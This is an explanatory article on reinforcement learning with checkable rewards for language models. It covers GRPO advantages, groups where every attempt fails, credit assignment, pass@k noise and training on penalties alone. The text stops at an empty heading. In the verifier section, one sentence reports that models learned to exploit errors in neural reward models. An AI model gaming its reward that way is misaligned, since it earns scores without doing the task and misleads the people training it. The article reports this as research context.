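# Learning from a language model's own failed attempts in reinforcement learning

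## How reinforcement learning with checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several complete solutions to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The method became prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During this kind of training, the accuracy of a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

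On hard problems, most of the solutions a model writes during training are wrong. A wrong solution can run to thousands of tokens, many of them sound, but the checking program returns a single score for the whole solution. Research on learning from failed attempts tries to extract more information from them, for instance by penalising failures more cleverly, having the model revise them, or locating the step that went wrong. Nearly all of this research modifies the same standard procedure.

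### Attempts and verifiers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a problem $x$ and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The complete response, including its reasoning, is called an attempt or rollout. Because each draw is random, the same problem can yield different attempts.

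The probability of a whole attempt $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th of the attempt's $T$ tokens, given the problem and the tokens before it. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ is its parameters. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) match this to the older vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Together they determine the next state, because appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome.

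A verifier gives each finished attempt a numerical score. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases. A further reward covered formatting, but no part of the score depended on whether the reasoning was valid. The company avoided neural reward models, which predict how good a response is, because it had seen models learn to exploit their errors during large-scale training. A rule is harder to exploit, but it gives only one bit of information about correctness per attempt.

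### The policy gradient

Training aims to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, averaged over problems and the attempts the model would make. Nobody can compute this average exactly because there are too many possible attempts. The verifier returns only a mark, without indicating how a small change in the parameters would have affected it, so the mark alone doesn't show which way to adjust them.

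The policy gradient gets around both difficulties. For a given problem, write the expected reward as a sum over attempts of probability times reward. Only the probability depends on $\theta$, and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over attempts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

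A computer can estimate this by sampling attempts. For each attempt, it computes the change in parameters that would raise the attempt's log-probability fastest and multiplies that change by the attempt's reward. It then averages the results over all the attempts and takes a small step in that direction.

With a reward of 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the plain policy gradient makes no use of failures, because their gradients are multiplied by zero. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $R$ lets failures contribute. If $b$ does not depend on the attempt, the expected update stays the same, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own attempts (their probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all rise together). A well-chosen $b$ also makes the estimate much less noisy. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage, and the update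 makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if the model solves a problem a quarter of the time and $b = 0.25$, a right attempt has an advantage of $+0.75$ and a wrong one $-0.25$.

Rewarding only successes gives the same update, when averaged over infinitely many attempts, as subtracting a baseline from the reward so that failures are also penalised. The two methods differ in practice because training uses only a handful of attempts per problem.

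### GRPO and the group of eight

The baseline should be roughly the expected score on the problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in earlier work, trains a second network, the critic, to predict this score at every token. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic by sampling a group of attempts at the same problem and using their average reward as the baseline. The group had 64 attempts in DeepSeekMath and 16 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and eight is common in academic experiments. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that, besides saving memory, GRPO cancels out the problem's difficulty because it compares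 attempts at the same problem.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts problems of differing difficulty on a common scale:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1 everything depends on the fraction $p$ of the group that is right. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Substituting these, as Li, Lan and Qi (2026) do in *When Right Meets Wrong*, gives

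$$A_{\text{right}} = +\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, then $p = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If seven of the eight are right, the standard deviation falls to 0.331, each right attempt gets only $+0.38$, and the single wrong one gets $-2.65$. The penalty for a wrong answer is more than four times as large in the second group because wrong answers are rarer there.

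| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Sum over the right attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

The wrong attempts always sum to the same amount with the opposite sign. So an individual failure counts for least on hard problems, where failures are plentiful, and for most on problems the model has nearly mastered. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. (The decimals depend on a convention. *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven here instead of eight and turns 1.73 and −0.58 into 1.62 and −0.54. In large groups the difference vanishes.)

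GRPO computes one advantage per attempt and applies it to every token in that attempt. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that all tokens of a correct response contribute positive gradients and all tokens of a wrong one contribute negative gradients. For example, a wrong attempt of 4,000 tokens might set up the problem properly, drop a minus sign at token 2,500, and then calculate correctly from the wrong value. In the group with two successes, all 4,000 tokens would receive −0.58, including the 2,499 before the error. Any pointless detours in a correct attempt from the same group would receive +1.73.

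Some of this cancels out. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence, its tokens get two upward pushes of 1.73 and six downward pushes of 0.58, which cancel. (They cancel exactly only if the attempts are equally long, because the original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length.) But long attempts soon diverge, and text that occurs in only one attempt is pushed up or down according to that attempt's result, whatever the text's own merits. Working out which tokens or steps caused the result is the problem of credit assignment.

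### Reusing attempts

Generating the attempts takes most of the time in a training run, so many systems use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the version that generated the attempts. GRPO, like PPO, therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. It clips this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. With those limits, if a token had probability 0.30 under the older model, a correct attempt stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.36, and an incorrect attempt stops pushing it down once it reaches 0.24.

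The clip is one-sided. Li and colleagues show algebraically that if a token in a wrong attempt has become more probable since the attempt was sampled, the penalty has no cap and grows with the ratio of the new probability to the old. Clip values vary widely. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used 10, where 0.2 is usual. DeepSeek said that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

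Attempts are on-policy data if the current model produced them, and off-policy data if they came from an older version, another model or a person. The derivation of the policy gradient assumes on-policy data. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), practical systems never quite satisfy this assumption, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities even from the same parameters. Asynchronous training deliberately widens this gap to keep the processors busy. It runs generation and training at the same time, so the current learner updates on responses from an older version of the model, which *COPC* (2026) calls a stale policy.

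The ratio corrects for this in principle, but for a whole attempt the correct ratio is a product over all tokens, so small differences compound. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000. A few attempts with huge ratios then dominate the update. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics using attempts from up to ten updates earlier, with ratios truncated at 8. The number of attempts that effectively contributed to each update shrank, and then accuracy collapsed. Fresh data seems to help even when accuracy doesn't collapse. In an experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, training on right answers sampled from the current model matched training on right answers from the initial model early on and clearly beat it later, when the two models had drifted apart.

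### Entropy

How different the attempts in a group are from one another depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy measures this. At one position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before position $t$. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The entropy of the policy is the average over positions and attempts.

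Entropy tends to fall during training, often very fast. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. Using each batch for one update instead of eight made little difference, so training on attempts from an older version of the model was not the cause. They estimate that, from the start of training, the token updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it.

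In the usual setup, clipping contributes somewhat to the loss of entropy. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's previous probability, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the update stops pushing it up. A common remedy raises the multiplier to 1.28. Xu and colleagues found that most tokens that reach the upper limit are ones whose updates would have increased entropy. When entropy is near zero, the eight attempts in a group are nearly identical, which leaves little to compare.

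### Pass@k, and how far to trust a score

Researchers usually report two kinds of result. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The estimator in general use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, sample $n \geq k$ attempts, count the number $c$ that are right, and compute

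$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

then average over the problems. The quotient is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no right one. With the earlier group, $n = 8$ and $c = 2$, there are 70 ways to pick four attempts, and 15 of them pick only wrong ones, so pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 = 0.79$. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate into $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$, which gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

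Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) interpret pass@1 as a measure of how confidently a model produces a right answer, and pass@k at large $k$ as a measure of what its reasoning can achieve when it can try many approaches. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$, which is why pass@k is central to the dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities.

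Much of the evidence comes from small open models and from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the most variation on the small AIME and AMC test sets, and recommend averaging at least ten runs.

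Averaging the score over $k$ attempts per problem reduces its variance. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives this variance as roughly $p(1-p)/(Qk)$ for a model with accuracy $p$ on $Q$ problems. For a model that scores 30% on 30 AIME problems, the standard deviation is 8.4 points with one attempt per problem and 2.1 points with 16. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points even with 16 attempts, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

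The formula somewhat overestimates the noise, because problems that a model always or never solves add none. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured the spread for one model with eight attempts per problem and found a pass@1 of 27.7 ± 2.0, where the formula predicts ± 2.9. Pass@8 varied much more, at 56.5 ± 5.5. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of one family of training methods, concludes that a gain of three points from a single evaluation is usually noise. It also reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, so scores on that exam may partly reflect recall. These spreads all come from evaluating one finished model, and retraining it with a different seed would add more variation.

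## Why failed attempts teach so little

Failed attempts teach little for two reasons. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same score, so GRPO makes no update. If some succeed, the failures do affect the update, but GRPO applies each attempt's score equally to thousands of tokens, most of which probably had little to do with the result. Sampling more attempts can solve the first problem, because one may succeed, but it is a slow and compute-intensive way to find out which step of a long attempt was wrong.

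### Groups with no success

When every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero. If the model's pass rate on a problem is $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. This probability is 92% for a pass rate of 1% and eight attempts, and 44% for a pass rate of 5% and 16 attempts.

| Pass rate | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
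| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | about 0 |

A group in which every attempt succeeds also has zero advantages, so *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds $p^G$ to get the total chance that a group gives no signal. By this formula, a group of eight is more likely than not to contain both right and wrong attempts only if the pass rate is between about 8% and 92%.

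The occasional success on a hard problem doesn't make up for all the empty groups. Let $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over right and wrong attempts. If a fraction $q$ of a group is right, GRPO's advantages give an average update of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}})$, ignoring clipping and differences in length. On a hard problem almost every mixed group has exactly one success, so $q = 1/G$, and such groups occur with probability of about $Gp$. Multiplying the two gives

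$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] \approx Gp \cdot \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}) = p\,\sqrt{G-1}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}})$$

So the expected update shrinks in proportion to $p$. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update from a group with one success, but a group with no successes still contributes nothing.

Small updates also keep the pass rate low, which keeps later updates small. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, analysed a simplified model with two possible responses and proved that the time GRPO needs to reach a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial pass rate. In their simulation, GRPO learned the easy problems readily but made no progress on the hard ones.

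Groups without a success are common in real training runs. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), a study from Meta and New York University, Feng, Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with 16 attempts each. Nearly 45% of groups had no correct attempt early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of groups had no correct attempt at the start of training on a curated set of Olympiad-level problems. These shares depend on how hard the problems are for the model, so they don't carry over to other set-ups.

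Estimating the share of wasted groups from a model's average pass rate can give a figure that is far too low. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The average pass rate was about 26%, so by the formula 9% of groups should have carried no signal, but the actual figure was 65%.

Much of this gap probably comes from differences in difficulty between problems. If a model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 25%, but no group contains both successes and failures. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that the actual share of groups without signal is never below the share predicted from the average pass rate. In one run with groups of four, the actual share was 69%.

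Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, warn that attempts in a group tend to fail in similar ways, which would make even the formula for a single problem too optimistic. This looks like the same effect described differently. The sampling software draws each attempt independently, so the formula is exact if $p$ is the true pass rate on that problem.

A group with zero advantages can still change the model slightly. Some versions of GRPO penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, and Xin points out that this penalty applies to every group. But the penalty only pulls the model back towards the reference and contains no information about the problem.

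There is less evidence on how much these groups hurt accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints, dividing each variant's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. This relative score had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of problems that had no correct attempt. That is consistent with all-failed groups slowing down learning, but a model that is better at mathematics will also fail fewer whole groups, so the causation could run the other way. Successive checkpoints of two methods also provide far fewer independent observations than there are points on the plot.

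An experiment in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* is more informative because it varied the group size deliberately. A variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation scored 28.4% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, with groups of four attempts and 81.7% with groups of eight. More attempts and a less noisy baseline may account for some of the improvement, but a 53-point gain is hard to explain if empty groups are harmless.

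### How much one mark can tell

Even in a mixed group, each attempt contributes only a pass or a fail. Information theory puts an upper limit on what such a mark can tell the learner:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Learning whether an attempt passed or failed gives an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses this calculation to argue that reinforcement learning is inefficient until a model is already fairly good at the task. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is unexpected, while a failure carries only 0.015 bits.

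A single pass-or-fail mark may cover a very long attempt. For attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a ceiling of 0.0001 bits learned per token, compared with roughly 3 bits per token when a model learns to predict ordinary text. At a pass rate of 1%, the ceiling falls below 0.00001 bits per token.

Some experimental evidence fits this picture. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Training the smallest set, about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the marks contained at most 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million parameters can store.

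Training can achieve a lot even when the reward can carry only a little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates. It argues that every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any given task. The essay accepts that these bits are few, but they are enough when the model needs only a small change and already succeeds some of the time. Neither condition is likely to hold on problems the model almost never solves.

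### Right on average, but noisy

Giving every token in an attempt the same credit assigns each token the right credit on average over many attempts, even though penalising all of them for one dropped minus sign seems plainly wrong.

Let $s_t$ be the problem plus the text before token $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the chance that the model reaches a right answer from there. A token's true contribution is the change it makes to that chance, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The policy gradient uses $R - b$ for every token instead, where $R$ is the attempt's reward and $b$ the baseline. Two steps connect them:

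1. Fix the text up to and including token $t$, and average over everything the model might write next. The average of $R$ is then $V(s_{t+1})$, by definition.
2. Replace $b$ with $V(s_t)$. This leaves the average update unchanged, as with any baseline that depends only on the earlier text.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

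The second step requires on-policy data, as the analysis in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes explicit. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) includes a related lemma: even a single on-policy attempt gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, provided the baseline was fixed before sampling. GRPO takes its baseline from the group itself, but for any one problem its expected update still points in the right direction. It is a positive multiple of $g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}$, and so is the true gradient. (Clipping and dividing by length can both disturb this.)

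Failed attempts teach little because the outcome of one attempt is a high-variance estimate of how good each step was. Suppose that one in eight attempts at a problem opens with a useful substitution, which raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%. The overall pass rate is then 22.5%, which we can use as the baseline. An attempt with the substitution has an advantage of $+0.775$ if it succeeds and $-0.225$ if it fails. The average is $0.4 \times 0.775 - 0.6 \times 0.225 = +0.175$, which is exactly how much the substitution raises the chance of success above the baseline. But 60% of the attempts that use the substitution fail, and the update from each of those makes a good step less likely.

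The noise is large compared with the signal. The advantage in this example has a standard deviation of 0.49, so even though the substitution doubles the chance of success, it takes about 30 attempts with it, or 250 attempts at the problem, before the average is two standard errors above zero. By the same calculation, a token that changes the chance by one percentage point would have to occur about 7,000 times. Training probably works anyway because useful habits, such as checking a result, recur across thousands of problems, so their noise can average out in a way that it can't for a step that matters in only one problem.

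Longer attempts have noisier gradients. An attempt's gradient is a sum of one term per token, and the random parts of these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that, across 128 responses, the squared deviation from the average gradient grew in proportion to the response's length in the part of the network examined.

Failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones, by an average of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens in earlier findings cited by Yang and colleagues. Some of this difference probably reflects difficulty, because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. Length limits also contribute. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) by default penalised any attempt that ran past the token limit, even if its reasoning was sound. When they excluded those attempts from the update, their model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to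 36%.

To find where failed attempts go wrong, Yang and colleagues also split each one into steps at line breaks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the first error. More than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. The exact share depends on Gemini's judgement, and the steps can be very short, but GRPO would evidently penalise dozens of sound steps in a typical failure along with the bad one.

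The original GRPO averages each attempt's loss over its length, which keeps long attempts from dominating the update. But each token of a 15,000-token failure then gets only a third of the penalty it would get in a 5,000-token failure. Yu and colleagues found that this penalized gibberish and repetition too weakly in very long attempts, so they switched to weighting all tokens equally.

Another way to reduce the noise is to estimate $V$ directly and credit each step with its own contribution. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) explains that observed rewards are unbiased but have high variance, and that using a learned estimate of $V$ lowers the variance but adds bias wherever the estimate is inaccurate.

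### Discarding groups and sampling adaptively

The standard workarounds address the missing signal but still give every part of an attempt the same credit. The best known is dynamic sampling, which Yu and colleagues introduced in DAPO, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DAPO samples 16 attempts at each problem, discards problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full, so every update uses the same number of informative problems. Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the system's components. But it was the last of five changes added, so the result doesn't show how much it would help alone.

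Discarding groups increases the compute needed to fill a batch. If a fraction $p_0$ of problems yields no signal, the software must sample $1/(1-p_0)$ times as many problems, as Zhang and colleagues note. That is 1.5 times as many at 35% and five times as many at 80%. Published comparisons can leave out this extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that papers using dynamic sampling count only the steps that update the model, and that the number of sampling steps may be around five times as high. Yu and colleagues respond that training time did not increase much, because the slowest attempts determine how long each round of generation takes and their model needed fewer updates. The extra attempts still use compute, however.

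*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less favourable results for dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement compared with training without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones. That doesn't match DAPO's rule, which discards whole groups of responses and never individual ones.

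*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) criticizes dynamic sampling for a different reason. On hard problems, dynamic sampling greatly increases the average penalty on a wrong attempt but barely changes the average reward for a right one. This is correct. Most wrong attempts belong to all-failed groups, where they would have received zero, so filtering out those groups raises the average penalty. Right attempts nearly always belong to mixed groups, which filtering keeps. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of strengthening the rare right ones. This seems too strong, because the upward and downward pushes within each remaining group still sum to zero.

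A more basic limitation is that discarding an all-failed group doesn't help the model learn to solve that problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO confines training to a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems, because hard ones rarely get through the filter. Reinforce-Ada instead gives hard problems more attempts.

How many more depends steeply on the pass rate. If the software keeps sampling one problem until it has at least one success and one failure, the expected number of attempts, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, is

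$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This comes to 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

Practical systems therefore limit the number of attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues begin with eight. If all eight fail, their method adds two at a time until one succeeds or it reaches the limit. When most attempts at a problem are wrong, it also discards some of the wrong ones. With the same total number of attempts as ordinary GRPO, this method cut training compute by about 48% and slightly improved accuracy. Most of the reduction came from updating the model on an average of 4.6 attempts per problem instead of 16. If a problem still has no success, the method replaces the observed pass rate of 0 in 8 with a cautious estimate of 1 in 10, which gives every failed attempt a small negative advantage.

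*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a similar staged search with a different fallback. If every attempt fails, the method replaces one with a correct answer the model found earlier in training, if it has found one. The stored answer is off-policy data, so it has the same problem as stale attempts. Stopping at the first success creates a subtler problem, because GRPO uses the share of correct attempts in the group as its baseline, and that share then tends to overstate the model's real pass rate.

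Researchers disagree about whether the hardest problems are worth the computation. Zhou and colleagues direct extra attempts to problems that are difficult but within reach, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* likewise gives low priority to problems that the model almost always fails. The case for limiting attempts is strong when pass rates are tiny. Yang and colleagues collected 334 competition problems that their model had failed in all of 128 attempts. When they sampled further attempts from scratch, the model found a right answer to only 40.

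## Training only on penalties for wrong answers

GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so it makes no update when all of them fail. A fixed penalty for every wrong answer needs no comparison, so it changes the model even when all eight attempts fail. Zhu and colleagues trained models only on their wrong attempts. Accuracy in mathematics rose almost as much as with GRPO, and the models kept more of the variety that ordinary training tends to reduce.

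The method comes from splitting the RLVR objective in two. If a right attempt scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the loss for a problem $x$ is the sum of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = +\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Minimising the first part, positive-sample reinforcement (PSR), raises the probability of correct attempts, while minimising the second, negative-sample reinforcement (NSR), lowers the probability of wrong ones. Training on one part alone means leaving the other part's attempts out of the update.

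### What one penalty does to the next token

At each position, a language model computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the model samples token $y$, the log-probability of that token responds to the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

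A penalty moves the logits in the opposite direction from a reward. It lowers the sampled token's logit by the step size times $1 - \pi_y$ and raises every other token's logit by the step size times that token's probability, $\pi_v$.

Suppose the model can continue with tokens A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It samples A, and the attempt is wrong. A penalty with a step size of one changes the logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, which gives new probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. If the model had instead sampled B in a correct attempt, the reward would have changed the logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1.

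| Update | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalise A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Reward B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Penalise C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Real training steps are much smaller and change parameters that all positions share, but they move the probabilities in the same directions. Rewarding B makes C less likely, although the attempt contained no evidence against C. Penalising A makes both B and C more likely, but B goes from three times as likely as C to 3.7 times as likely. The penalty therefore strengthens the model's existing preference for B over C, which helps if B is the right continuation but leaves C further behind B if C is right.

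Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties preserve diversity for this reason. That holds when the penalised token is likely, as in the second row. Penalising the unlikely token C instead lowers entropy, because most of the freed probability goes to A, and even B becomes less likely. B might have been the right continuation, and Deng and colleagues found that penalties can hold back the probability of right answers in GRPO. But a model samples its likelier tokens more often, so penalties on tokens like A are more common.

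Zhu and colleagues derive a slightly different formula from the one above. They differentiate the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every change by $\pi_y$. The sampled token's logit then falls by $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$. For A this is 0.24 instead of 0.40, but for a token with a probability of 1% it is 0.0099 instead of 0.99. By this formula, penalties would hardly affect unlikely tokens and would most strongly affect tokens with a probability of 50%.

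The experiments evidently used a different loss. The paper's appendix defines the training objective with the clipped ratio of new to old token probability, as in PPO and GRPO. Dividing by the old probability cancels the extra factor, and the cancellation is exact while the new and old models are still the same. The released code, *RLVR-Decomposed* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this because it builds on the reinforcement-learning library verl and selects PSR or NSR through the advantage setting. The formula without the factor therefore better describes the training, which pushed hardest on unlikely tokens in wrong attempts.

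Both formulas give very small updates for tokens the model gives high probability. The logit of a token at 99% falls by only about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues consider this a strength, because wrong attempts are full of correct grammar and standard phrases that training should not change. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) considers it a weakness. It gives the squared size of the gradient as $(1-\pi_y)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} \pi_v^2$, which is close to zero when the model is confident, and concludes that a uniform penalty of −1 does little to correct confident errors. Both views are correct, because the size of the update depends only on the model's confidence, so small updates preserve confident errors as well as correct grammar.

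### The same gradient with a different baseline

The PSR and NSR losses differ only by a constant. If $p$ is the pass rate, then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -p$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 - p$.

PSR is the policy gradient with a baseline of 0, and NSR is the same gradient with a baseline of 1, which gives right attempts an advantage of 0 and wrong attempts an advantage of −1. Since the choice of baseline doesn't affect the average update, any difference between the two methods must come from small samples, finite steps, clipping, and averaging over attempts of different lengths.

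Small samples could plausibly explain why rewards and penalties affect diversity differently. If a token has a probability of 90% and every attempt earns a reward, nine draws out of ten raise the token's logit by 0.1, and the tenth lowers it by 0.9. The average change is zero, but a run of typical draws makes the model steadily more certain. Penalties reverse the signs, so typical draws make it less certain. For a token at 99.9%, the balancing draw comes once in a thousand times, and a training run may never include it.

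For the same reason, a fixed penalty provides little useful signal when every attempt in a group fails. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all attempts, so penalising one wrong attempt has, on average, $p/(1-p)$ times the effect of rewarding a right one. At a pass rate of 1%, eight penalties together push the model towards right answers about 8% as strongly as a single reward would. The rest of the update is noise for that problem, although penalising a bad habit may still help on other problems.

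### Results on Qwen models

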